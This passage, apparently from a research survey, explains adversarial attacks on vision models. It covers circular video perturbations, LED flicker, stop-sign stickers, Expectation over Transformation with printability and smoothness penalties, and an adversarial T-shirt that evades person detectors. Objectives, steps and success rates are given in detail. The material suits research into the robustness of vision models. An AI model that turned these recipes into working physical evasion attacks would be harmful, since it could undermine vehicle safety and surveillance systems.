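A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every frame, so timing does not matter if the detector handles each frame separately. Other video models take several frames at once. A video classifier, for example, assigns a short clip one action label, such as "bowling". An attacker can use a different pattern for each frame of the clip but usually does not know at which frame the classifier starts a new clip, so the sequence of patterns has to work at any time offset.

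The two best-known attacks that address this problem target video classifiers, not object detectors. In *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Neupane and colleagues attacked C3D, a classifier that takes 16-frame clips. Their attack repeats a sequence of 16 patterns, p₁ to p₁₆, for as long as the video runs. If a clip starts at the ninth pattern, the classifier receives p₉ to p₁₆ followed by p₁ to p₈, an order that an ordinary attack is not designed to handle.

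The 2018 preprint *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* shows how much a perturbation depends on the frame's position in a clip. Li and colleagues used a standard iterative attack to compute perturbations for the same frame at different positions. The correlation between the perturbations for the first and second positions was only 0.40, where 1 would mean the same pattern. For positions far apart, it sometimes fell below 0.2.

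Their solution was a circular perturbation. A generator network produces the 16 patterns, and the training shifts them by every offset from 0 to 15, moving the patterns from one end of the sequence to the other. The generator therefore learns a sequence that works wherever the clip begins. The attack was also meant to be selective and hide only one chosen action. For each offset, the training minimises

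λ · Σ −log(1 − Q(x + p)) + Σ −log Q(x + p)

where p is the shifted sequence and Q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct action. The first sum covers clips of the chosen action and pushes Q down. The second covers all other clips and keeps Q up. The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims.

Without the second sum, the attack was conspicuous. A plain universal perturbation made the classifier miss 84.01 percent of clips of someone applying lipstick and correctly label only 45.2 percent of the other clips. With the second sum, the classifier missed 84.49 percent of the lipstick clips and correctly labelled 88.03 percent of the others. Both results assume that the attacker knows exactly where each clip begins. The next table shows how often the classifier mislabelled the chosen action, averaged over all offsets.

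| Chosen action | No attack | Ordinary sequence | Circular sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | 4.5% | 68.26% | 84% |
| Sliding a hand to the right | 12.9% | 52.42% | 85.14% |
| Shaking a hand | 6.3% | 57.78% | 79.03% |

Li and colleagues also tried the simplest sequence, which repeats one pattern on all 16 frames. It works at any offset because every frame gets the same pattern. On the lipstick clips and the sliding hand, it did about as well as the circular sequence. On the shaking hand it reached only 70.92 percent, probably because the classifier needs to follow the movement to recognise that gesture, and a constant pattern does little to disturb movement.

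Pony, Naeh and Mannor, in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, used even simpler patterns. They shifted the colour of every pixel in a frame by the same amount, so each frame needs only three numbers, for red, green and blue. A clip for I3D, their main target, has 90 frames and so needs 270 numbers. A single flicker sequence made I3D mislabel 93 percent of the test videos that it had classified correctly before. When they trained the sequence with random time shifts, it worked at any offset and still succeeded on 83.1 percent.

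The flicker had to be strong, with an average change of 18 percent of the full brightness range in the version that works at any offset. Pony and colleagues also tested random sequences to see how much any strong flicker would achieve. Random jumps between the two extreme values, at the same maximum strength as the 93 percent attack, fooled I3D on 48 percent of videos. Shuffling the optimised values across frames and colours reduced their success to 42 percent. The order therefore accounts for a large part of the effect. A detector that processes frames one at a time does not respond to their order, and each flash affects it only as a change in lighting.

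A clear advantage of flicker is that a lamp can produce it. Pony and colleagues sent their sequence over Wi-Fi to a coloured LED bulb in a room where a camera was filming. They set the normal light to about half the bulb's maximum, so that it could become both brighter and darker, and corrected for the camera's response to each colour. In one example, I3D labelled a person who was ironing as "drawing" while the bulb flickered. The label changed only after the classifier's 90-frame buffer had filled with altered frames. They demonstrated the attack on selected scenes and gave no physical success rate to compare with the 83.1 percent. They also acknowledge that people can see the universal flicker.

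### A structured pattern for a fixed camera

*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) attacks Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object, in footage from fixed cameras. The attack uses a universal perturbation designed to hide objects while lying mostly in the background, where it looks less suspicious than noise that moves with people.

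They achieved this structure by penalising the pattern's nuclear norm. Each colour channel of the pattern is a table of numbers, one for each pixel. The simplest kind of table comes from multiplying a vertical profile by a horizontal one. For example, the vertical profile (1, 2) and the horizontal profile (3, 0, 1) give the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). On a whole image, such a layer looks like stripes or a woven cloth. Any pattern is a sum of layers of this kind, each with a strength called its singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of those strengths. The attack minimises

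−(average loss over all frames) + λ₁ · ‖δ‖\* + (λ₂/2) · ‖δ‖²

for the three colour channels together. The first term rewards detection errors. The second is the nuclear norm and pushes weak layers to zero, so that a few strong ones remain. The third keeps the pattern faint overall.

Jacob and colleagues tested their method, AO-Exp, on seven camera views from the surveillance benchmark PETS 2009, three views of a university building in Lausanne, and 15 clips from a public webcam at an intersection in Coldwater, Michigan. They compared it with two earlier ways of computing structured patterns, FW-Nucl and LoRa-PGD, and ran LoRa-PGD with three different limits on the number of layers. The table shows how many boxes the detector drew after the attack, as a percentage of those it drew on clean video.

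| Method | PETS 2009 | Coldwater |
|---|---|---|
| FW-Nucl | 104% | 82% |
| LoRa-PGD, 10% of layers | 94% | 48% |
| LoRa-PGD, 50% of layers | 67% | 41% |
| LoRa-PGD, all layers | 63% | 34% |
| AO-Exp | 6% | 19% |
| AO-Exp, strongest layer only | 45% | 42% |

AO-Exp also left the fewest boxes in the Lausanne footage. On PETS, its pattern had a nuclear norm of 41.3, compared with about 60 for the two stronger versions of LoRa-PGD. Keeping only the strongest layer reduced the norm to 17.7 but left many more boxes.

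The 6 percent came from an easier test than the TOG results, which look much worse. Chow and colleagues trained on one set of photos and tested on another, whereas Jacob and colleagues fitted each pattern to the frames of one clip and tested it on that same clip, not on later footage. The pattern is universal in that all frames of the clip share it. Against a live camera, an attacker would have to record some video, compute the pattern and hope that it still works when different people walk past. A fixed background makes this plausible, but the experiment did not measure how many detection boxes would reappear on new footage. The method also needs full access to the detector, and Jacob and colleagues name the fixed camera as a limitation.

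Shen, Liu and Ding (November 2026) showed in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* that a universal pattern can work on new videos, though they attacked models for segmentation rather than object detection. In video object segmentation, a user marks an object in the first frame, and the model outlines it in later frames using a memory of its appearance. Shen and colleagues trained one faint pattern, which changes each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, to corrupt both the first stored memory and the later search for the object. On 30 videos not used in training, it reduced the accuracy score of the SAM3 model from 92.2 to 8.4, while the best earlier universal attack reduced it to 55.4.

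The pattern still worked when the attack began partway through a video, at frame 20, cutting the score by at least half on 88.1 percent of the frames that the model normally handled well. SAM3 can also search for objects by description, such as "man in jeans", which is closer to ordinary detection. On one set of these searches, the detection part of the score fell from 44.7 to 1.2. Like the others, this attack requires the target model's weights during training.

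### What advance computation leaves unsolved

Universal perturbations solve the speed problem for an attacker who can alter the digital stream, because the attacker's software no longer computes gradients while the video runs. It still has to unpack each frame, add the perturbation and pass the frame on. Adding the perturbation takes about 1.4 milliseconds on a graphics card from 2019.

The attacker still needs write access, and the strongest results all come from patterns trained on the target model. As with a trained generator, the attacker has to start again if the owner changes the detector. Getting the new weights is much harder than repeating the eight hours of training.

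Such a pattern is even harder to use in the physical world. Li and colleagues suggest putting a single-frame pattern on transparent foil over the lens, but they did not test it. A pixel-aligned change of 8 or 10 brightness levels across the whole frame would be difficult to reproduce with foil. A printed patch is also computed once and used in every frame, but it has to remain effective throughout the capture process.

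## Stop-sign stickers that survive distance, angle, light and printing

In mid-2017 nobody had shown that a printed pattern could fool an object detector through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues had fooled a classifier with photographs of altered prints, but they held the camera almost straight in front of the paper. A camera in a moving car records a road sign at many sizes and angles as the car approaches. Researchers disagreed about whether one fixed pattern could work across all these views, and the dispute popularised techniques that most later printed attacks use.

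### The objection

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered stop signs posed little danger to self-driving cars. They cropped the signs out of 100 photos and altered each crop in three ways, all meant to make a YOLO detector find nothing. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, this was like viewing a real sign from a few metres away. The table shows how many of the printed signs YOLO detected.

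| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, a slower optimisation method | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres but made almost no difference at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that an adversarial pattern works only within a narrow range of distances, because the camera loses the pattern's fine detail as the sign gets smaller in the picture. A car would soon leave that range, and its software could still recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

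The researchers also fixed large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO rarely got the altered signs wrong. It labelled one of them a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others.

The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72 percent of the unaltered prints, which left few detections for an attack to suppress. Lu and colleagues also designed the attack to push the detector's entire output towards zero, including the box coordinates, which are irrelevant to hiding a sign, and they acknowledged that this may have weakened the attack. Most importantly, they computed each pattern for a single view. The experiment showed that such patterns fail in other views, but it did not test whether a pattern made for many views would also fail.

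In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed a method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) to make patterns that still work when distance, angle, light and printing vary. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a car, starting about 75 metres away. Their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8 percent of the sampled frames. A printed poster covering the whole sign had the same effect in every sampled frame. However, the target was a classifier rather than a detector, and the researchers cropped each frame to the sign before classifying it.

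Lu and colleagues replied in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the published footage, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. In their view, cropping each sign closely and resizing it removes most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign first, and its boxes rarely fit exactly, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing. They saw no evidence that any pattern could fool a detector under all these changes.

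The RP2 experiments partly support this argument. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images less carefully, the stickers produced the chosen wrong label about 70 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent in their stationary tests. Exact cropping had clearly helped the stickers, but they still had a large effect without it.

### Expectation over Transformation

The standard way to make a pattern work in many views is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They attacked classifiers, but the idea also applies to detectors.

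Let t stand for one combination of distance, angle, lighting and other distortions. Let A(x, δ, t) be the image that results from distorting the pattern δ by t and placing it in the scene x. If the attacker knew t and x, this would be an ordinary attack on one image, which minimises the loss L(A(x, δ, t), ∅; θ). Since the attacker does not know them, EOT minimises the average loss over a range of scenes X and distortions T:

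minimise over δ: E[ L(A(x, δ, t), ∅; θ) ], with x drawn from X and t from T

E stands for the expected value, or average. A universal perturbation is also the result of minimising an average, but over images alone.

There are infinitely many possible views, so the attacker cannot calculate this average exactly. But X and T do not depend on the pattern, which means that the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. A random sample of K views therefore gives an estimate:

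∇E[L] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇L(A(xₖ, δ, tₖ), ∅; θ)

Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Draw K random scenes and distortions.
2. Put the distorted pattern into each scene and run the detector.
3. Calculate how each pixel of the original pattern affects the loss in each view.
4. Average these gradients and change the pattern accordingly.
5. Draw new views and repeat.

A small sample of views gives a noisy estimate, but the attacker draws a new sample at every step, so the errors tend to cancel out. Four times as many views would halve the noise but take about four times as long. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), an attack on traffic-sign classifiers, uses four views per step for this reason. Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step for their three-dimensional objects but reused up to 80 percent of them in the next step, because rendering new ones was slow.

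Step 3 requires distortions through which the attacker can calculate a gradient. Suppose the distortion halves the size of the pattern, so that each pixel in the result is the average of four original pixels. Each of the four receives a quarter of that pixel's gradient. A fine chequerboard that alternates between +8 and −8 averages to zero, so it has no effect on the detector in this view and does not help the optimisation. Larger blotches survive the shrinking. This is how EOT deals with the loss of detail that Lu and colleagues observed.

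The attacker has to choose the distortions and their ranges. The table compares the settings of Athalye and colleagues with the defaults in *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate patches. Additive values are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Distortion | Athalye and colleagues, flat images | Athalye and colleagues, 3D-printed objects | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 to 1.4 times | Camera distance from 2.5 to 3.0 units | 0.7 to 1.25 times |
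| Rotation | Up to 22.5° either way | Any | Up to 20° either way |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | ±0.15, and 0.5 to 2 times | 0.75 to 1.25 times |
| Colour error | – | ±0.15, and 0.7 to 1.3 times, for each colour channel | 0.75 to 1.25 times |
| Position | Anywhere in the picture | Small shifts | Shifts of up to 12 pixels |
| Random noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blur, JPEG compression, lower resolution | – | – | Yes |

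*AdvScene* also varies perspective, contrast and cropping, and uses eight views per step. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), patch attacks now usually include EOT, and some add more complicated distortions, such as folds and creases in cloth.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle with a computed surface pattern. In 100 photos from various viewpoints, a standard classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. The classifier labelled a similarly altered baseball an espresso 59 times and a baseball 10 times.

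EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range. Widening the range helps, but Athalye and colleagues found that it generally requires a stronger and therefore more visible pattern. A range can also be so wide that no pattern works throughout it.

### Smooth patterns and printable colours

Attackers often add two penalties to the EOT objective. One of them is total variation (TV), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

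TV(δ) = Σᵢⱼ ( |δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ| + |δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − δᵢ,ⱼ| )

Here i and j are the row and column of a pixel. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1. Minimising total variation favours larger areas of similar colour, which a camera can pick up from further away. When Eykholt and colleagues extended RP2 to detectors, they first limited the overall strength of the pattern, as in the original method. This produced pixelated patterns that worked less well at a distance. Minimising total variation instead increased the range.

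Total variation measures differences on the printed pattern and does not model the camera, so the penalty does not depend on how many pixels the sign will occupy in the picture. A gradual rise from 0 to 1 also gets the same penalty as a single sharp edge, although blur affects them differently. The attacker has to choose the weight of the penalty by trial and error, and too much weight turns the pattern into a plain surface that no longer affects the detector.

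The other penalty is the non-printability score (NPS), which Sharif and colleagues introduced in 2016 for printed glasses frames that fooled face recognition. RP2 uses this form:

NPS(δ) = Σ꜀ Πₚ |c − p|

The sum covers every colour c in the pattern, and the product covers every colour p on a list of colours the printer can produce. If c is on the list, one factor is zero, so c adds no penalty. Suppose a printer can produce only black (0), mid-grey (0.5) and white (1). A pixel of 0.5 has no penalty, and one of 0.75 has a penalty of 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.047.

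The product has a drawback, because multiplying many numbers below 1 gives a result close to zero. A colour at a distance of 0.5 from each of 30 printable colours gets a penalty of about one billionth. Many later attacks therefore use only the distance to the nearest printable colour.

Neither version predicts how a colour will look to the camera. A printer may be able to produce a certain red but print a different one when the file specifies it, and the colour the camera records also depends on the paper and the light. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) criticises well-known attacks on signs and clothing for using a fixed list of colours instead of measurements from the printer used. Athalye and colleagues avoided such a list by including random colour errors in EOT, and some clothing attacks use photos of test prints to predict how each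 colour will come out.

### Two replies with real signs

In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues used EOT against Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each one. They trained the pattern to produce a wrong label in every proposed region, averaging over random backgrounds, sizes, positions and rotations. The stage that filters overlapping regions has no useful gradient, so they ran it normally and treated the surviving regions as fixed when calculating each update to the pattern.

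They penalised the difference from a real stop sign instead of total variation or a printability score. They changed only the red area so that people could still read the white lettering. They made three patterns, one meant to look like a person to the detector, one like a sports ball and one like anything except a stop sign.

Indoors, Chen and colleagues photographed each print from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. Faster R-CNN failed to recognise the person and sports-ball signs in 14 of the 15 photos, and the third sign in 11. It recognised all three at 60 degrees, an angle that the training had not simulated. A fainter version of the person pattern worked in only two photos.

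They then placed each altered sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair at 8 to 24 kilometres per hour, starting about 60 metres away. A phone on the windscreen recorded 24 frames per second. They counted any detection with a confidence of at least 30 percent, a stricter test of the attack than the software's default of 50 percent.

| Pattern | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
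|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong label | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector recognised the real sign in every frame, so poor lighting or distance cannot explain the failures.

Eykholt and colleagues had meanwhile adapted RP2 to YOLOv2. In December 2017 they published a brief *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), with a video in which YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close to it. The method and full results followed in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). In their first trials, the patterns had stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they added random positions and rotations to the training. The new version of RP2 minimises

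E[ highest stop-sign score of any box ] + λ · TV(m ⊙ δ) + NPS(m ⊙ δ)

The mask m limits the pattern to the sign's surface, and λ weights the smoothness penalty. Using the highest score in each view makes sense because one remaining box is enough to reveal the sign.

They filmed a full poster and a pair of rectangular stickers, starting 30 feet (9 metres) away and continuing until the sign left the picture. They had computed the patterns for YOLOv2, but also ran Faster R-CNN on the videos. The table shows the frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

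| Altered sign | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

These figures are less convincing than those from the ShapeShifter drives. Eykholt and colleagues do not report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign under the same conditions, so some of the misses may not have been caused by the pattern. Their Faster R-CNN also required 80 percent confidence, so a sign detected at 70 percent counted as hidden.

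They also briefly tested an appearing attack. With several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLOv2 falsely detected stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video.

### How far the replies answered the objection

Lu and two of the original co-authors had already revised their position. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they computed patterns from frames of several videos and fooled Faster R-CNN with printed signs. Two of their three patterns hardly worked in print. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the third, much more extreme pattern in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign.

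The attack worked well mainly against trees, where the sign's dark pattern did not stand out. By their counts, the detector found the extreme sign in 13 of 77 frames against trees and 65 of 132 against the sky, compared with 71 of 77 and 80 of 128 for the ordinary sign. Their attempts to fool the detector with small stickers on part of the sign succeeded only occasionally.

ShapeShifter gives a better answer to the original objection, disproving the idea that a car's movement is enough to defeat such patterns. Over a 60-metre approach, with no manual cropping, the detector recognised the altered signs in only one of 1,217 frames, so a majority vote across frames would not have helped. But the result comes from one drive per pattern, at low speed and with full access to the detector.

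The RP2 results are a weaker answer to the objection. The detector tests covered only the last 9 metres before the sign, which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels in about 0.65 seconds, too late to stop. Eykholt and colleagues left tests from moving vehicles to future work. Outdoors, the stickers made YOLOv2 miss the sign in 63.5 percent of frames, enough to defeat a simple majority vote across frames, but they would clearly fail to do so against Faster R-CNN.

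Neither reply showed that a sign would fool an unknown detector. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on their 15 indoor photos of the "any wrong label" sign. Six found a stop sign in every photo, and the seventh found one in 12 of the 15. The person pattern transferred better to some models, but others still detected the sign in nearly every photo. These experiments also tested detectors on recorded video rather than in complete cars. Researchers later repeated sign attacks on production vehicles.

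*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised the more practical objection that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes far less skill. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The criticism is fair for a poster that anyone can recognise as tampering, but a sign that drivers can still read may stay up longer than one with a bag over it.

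### Average and worst-case robustness

A pattern with a low average loss can still fail in some views. Suppose an attacker compares two patterns in three views, and the detector reports a stop sign when its score is at least 0.5.

| Pattern | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

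Pattern B hides the sign in all three views, while pattern A fails in the third. If the loss is the detector's score, EOT still selects A because its mean score is lower. A's very low scores in the first two views offset its failure in the third, even though lowering a score from 0.4 to 0.1 doesn't hide the sign any better.

The attacker can correct this in two ways. The first is to keep the average but count only the part of each score above the threshold. A then has a loss of 0.4 in one view and zero in the others, an average of 0.13, while B has a loss of zero. The second is the worst-case approach, which minimises the highest score over all views. This also favours B, whose highest score is 0.4, compared with 0.9 for A.

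The worst-case approach can also favour a poor pattern. Pattern C, which scores 0.6 in all three views, has a lower maximum than A but does not hide the sign in any of them. If the set of views includes one in which no pattern can work, such as a very steep angle, that view determines the maximum and the optimisation may neglect all the others.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (2019), combined the two approaches. Their attack gives each of K types of distortion a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and solves

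minimise over δ, maximise over w: Σᵢ wᵢ Fᵢ(δ) − (γ/2) · Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

Fᵢ is the loss under distortion i. The attack alternates between improving the pattern and shifting weight towards the distortions where the pattern does worst. The second term keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. With a very large γ they stay equal, which gives ordinary EOT, and with γ near zero almost all the weight goes to the worst case. If γ is 2 in the example above, the weights for pattern A become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A's total is then 0.47, compared with 0.40 for B, so B is the better pattern for the attack.

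Wang and colleagues tested this on four classifiers with small digital photos. They used six versions of each photo: the original, two mirror images, a cropped version and two with altered brightness or tones. On average, EOT fooled the classifiers on 87.8 percent of individual versions, but on all six versions for only 61.4 percent of photos. The weighted attack raised these figures to 88.8 and 67.1 percent. The improvement is modest, and six fixed distortions are much easier to handle than every possible view of a road sign.

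The difference between the two EOT figures is also a reason to be careful with success rates for video, because neither the mean nor the maximum takes the order of the frames into account. When a detector misses a sign in 63.5 percent of frames, the car has plenty of time to stop if the detections come at the beginning of the approach, but may not if they all come at the end.

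## Printed clothing that hides a moving person

Hiding a person from a detector is harder than hiding a stop sign, because stop signs are flat, rigid and nearly identical, while people differ in size, pose and dress. A print on a shirt also stretches and creases as its wearer walks, so an attacker can't know exactly what surface the pattern will cover. The first well-known attack on person detection avoided the stretching and creasing by using cardboard instead of cloth.

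### A cardboard patch

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres that a person holds in front of the body to hide from YOLOv2. They ran the detector on pedestrian photos from the INRIA dataset and pasted the patch at the same relative position in every person's box. Following the EOT approach, they gave each copy a random size, brightness, contrast and rotation, and added noise. They then adjusted the patch's pixels to reduce

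L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

The first two terms are the printability and smoothness penalties used in the stop-sign attacks, with weights α and β found by trial. L_obj is the detector's highest confidence that any one box in the picture contains an object. Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the probability of the class "person", or the product of that probability and the object confidence. The table shows how many people YOLOv2 still found in INRIA test photos with each patch pasted in digitally.

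| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Trained to lower the person probability | 77.58% |
| Trained to lower the product | 39.31% |
| Trained to lower the object confidence | 26.46% |

The first figure is 100 percent by definition, because the people YOLOv2 found in the unaltered photos served as the reference. Lowering the class probability tends to change the person's label rather than remove the box. One pattern trained on the product looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one.

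The only physical evidence from Thys and colleagues is a published demonstration video of people holding the printed patch. They judged that the patch worked quite well if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. The patch also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

### Measuring how cloth moves

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, put the pattern on a shirt. To simulate the cloth realistically during training, they first had to measure how a print deforms on a walking person. They printed a checkerboard on a shirt and filmed people wearing it. The corners where the squares meet form a grid of 8 by 16 points, which camera-calibration software can locate automatically. For any two frames, the method works as follows:

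1. Mark the four corners of the shirt's printed area by hand, and use them to correct for the change in perspective.
2. Match each grid point in one frame to the nearest grid point in the other, and drop pairs that are too far apart.
3. Fit a smooth deformation that carries each point to its partner.
4. Apply the same deformation to the adversarial pattern.

The deformation in step 3 is a thin plate spline (TPS), named after a thin metal sheet that bends as gently as possible through fixed points. For a pixel with horizontal position φ and vertical position ψ, the horizontal shift is

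Δ(φ, ψ) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ · U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

Here rᵢ is the pixel's distance from grid point i. A second formula of the same form, with its own coefficients, gives the vertical shift. The three a-terms move, stretch and slant the cloth as a flat sheet. With a₀ = 5, a₁ = 0.1 and all other coefficients at zero, a pixel at φ = 0 moves 5 pixels and one at φ = 100 moves 15, so the cloth shifts sideways and becomes 10 percent wider. The sum adds local bends.

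If the software finds all 128 points, each direction has 131 unknown coefficients. The measured shifts provide 128 linear equations, and three more equations keep the bending terms from duplicating the flat ones. The solution gives a plausible shift for every pixel between the grid points. It doesn't reproduce folds that cover part of the print or the shadows in a crease.

### From digital colours to printed ones

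Xu and colleagues printed 960 colours on a T-shirt, photographed them with an iPhone X and fitted a formula that predicts the photographed colour from the digital one. They used this formula instead of the non-printability score, whose weight is hard to choose and whose abrupt changes of slope make the optimisation harder. The formula is a quadratic polynomial, so the predicted red value depends on the digital red, green and blue values, their squares and their products. Because the formula is smooth, the attacker can calculate gradients through it and optimise the colours as the camera will record them. The formula describes one combination of printer, fabric, phone and lighting, and another combination would need a new set of test colours.

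Each simulated training frame combines all these effects:

x′ = t_env( A + t( B − C + t_colour( M ⊙ t_TPS(δ + μv) ) ) )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- δ + μv is the pattern with a little random noise.
- t_TPS bends it like the cloth in a recorded frame.
- M cuts it to the area of the shirt.
- t_colour converts its colours to printed ones.
- B − C is the person with the shirt area blanked out, and the pattern fills the gap.
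- t changes the size, brightness, contrast, noise and blur of the whole person. The size varies from half to double.
- A is the background, and t_env changes the brightness of the complete scene.

The optimisation minimises the average of a loss f over all frames and random changes, plus λ times the total variation of the pattern. For one frame, the loss is

f(x′) = maxⱼ max(pⱼ, ν), taken over all boxes j that overlap the person sufficiently

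where pⱼ is the person score of box j and ν is a threshold. Suppose ν is 0.3 and three boxes on the wearer score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is 0.8, so the next step works on the first box. Once every box is below 0.3, the loss stays at 0.3, and the frame no longer affects the pattern. Training therefore concentrates on frames in which the detector still finds the wearer.

A pattern that scores higher in digital tests can do worse in physical ones. With the weight λ set to 1, the pattern had fine detail and succeeded in 82 percent of digital test frames but only 51 percent of physical ones. With λ = 3, the pattern was smoother, and its success rate fell to 74 percent in digital frames but rose to 57 percent in physical ones.

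### How well the shirt worked

Xu and colleagues recorded 40 checkerboard videos, totalling 2,003 frames, in an office, a lift, a hallway and two streets. They describe all 40 as training data in the text, but in their detailed breakdown they assign 30 to training and 10 to the digital test. For the physical test they filmed 24 new videos, totalling 928 frames, partly in places not in the training data. Two or three people walked through each scene, one of them in an adversarial shirt. The success rates below are percentages of frames.

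| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues' method without TPS | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues' full method | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Xu and colleagues got the 18 percent by running the earlier method's code on their own videos and printing the result on a shirt. The method's training had never simulated a shirt's folds, so the figure does not measure how well the cardboard patch works. The middle row is a better test of the spline, which raised the printed shirt's score against YOLOv2 by 20 percentage points.

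Both detectors reported a person only at a score of 0.7 or higher. At that threshold they detected people in ordinary clothes more than 97 percent of the time, so chance misses explain little of the result. But the threshold is high. A wearer who scored 0.6 counted as hidden, while current Ultralytics software would draw a box at 0.25. Even at 0.7, a shirt that hides its wearer in 57 percent of frames leaves about 13 detections per second in 30-frame-per-second video.

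The shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 was 64 percent indoors, 47 percent outdoors and 59 percent in new places with new people. In further tests, five people who had not appeared in the earlier recordings wore the shirt in front of two phones. The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees off centre. At 30 degrees the success rate dropped sharply because part of the print turned out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly.

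The shirt's success also varied with the wearer's posture. At a distance of 1 to 2 metres, it succeeded in 63 percent of frames when the wearer ran on the spot, 53 percent when crouching and 32 percent when sitting, which hid more of the print. Busy surroundings made less difference. The shirt succeeded in 73 percent of frames in an office, 65 percent in a car park and 54 percent at a crossroads.

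### One pattern against two detectors

In digital tests, a pattern made for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other detector in only 10 to 13 percent of frames. An attacker who does not know which detector a camera uses could train a single pattern on both. The simplest way is to minimise the average of the two losses, but the optimisation may then make little progress on the detector that is harder to fool.

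Xu and colleagues used the min-max method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues had tried on small photos, but weighted detectors instead of distortions. They set γ, which keeps the weights from becoming too unequal, to 1. With two detectors, the best weight for the first is then 0.5 + (φ₁ − φ₂)/2, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the average losses against the first and second detectors. If Faster R-CNN gives the wearer a score of 0.8 and YOLOv2 gives 0.4, the weights become 0.7 and 0.3. The next update therefore mainly targets Faster R-CNN, and the weights shift again as the gap closes.

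| Training | Success against Faster R-CNN | Success against YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the detector under test | 61% | 74% |
| On both, plain average | 32% | 60% |
| On both, min-max | 47% | 53% |

Min-max training improved the weaker result by 15 points but lowered the result against YOLOv2 by 7 points. It is the better choice for an attacker who may face either detector. These are digital results, so they don't show whether the advantage would hold on a printed shirt. The method also accounts only for detectors that the attacker included in the training.

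### A sweatshirt with a different result

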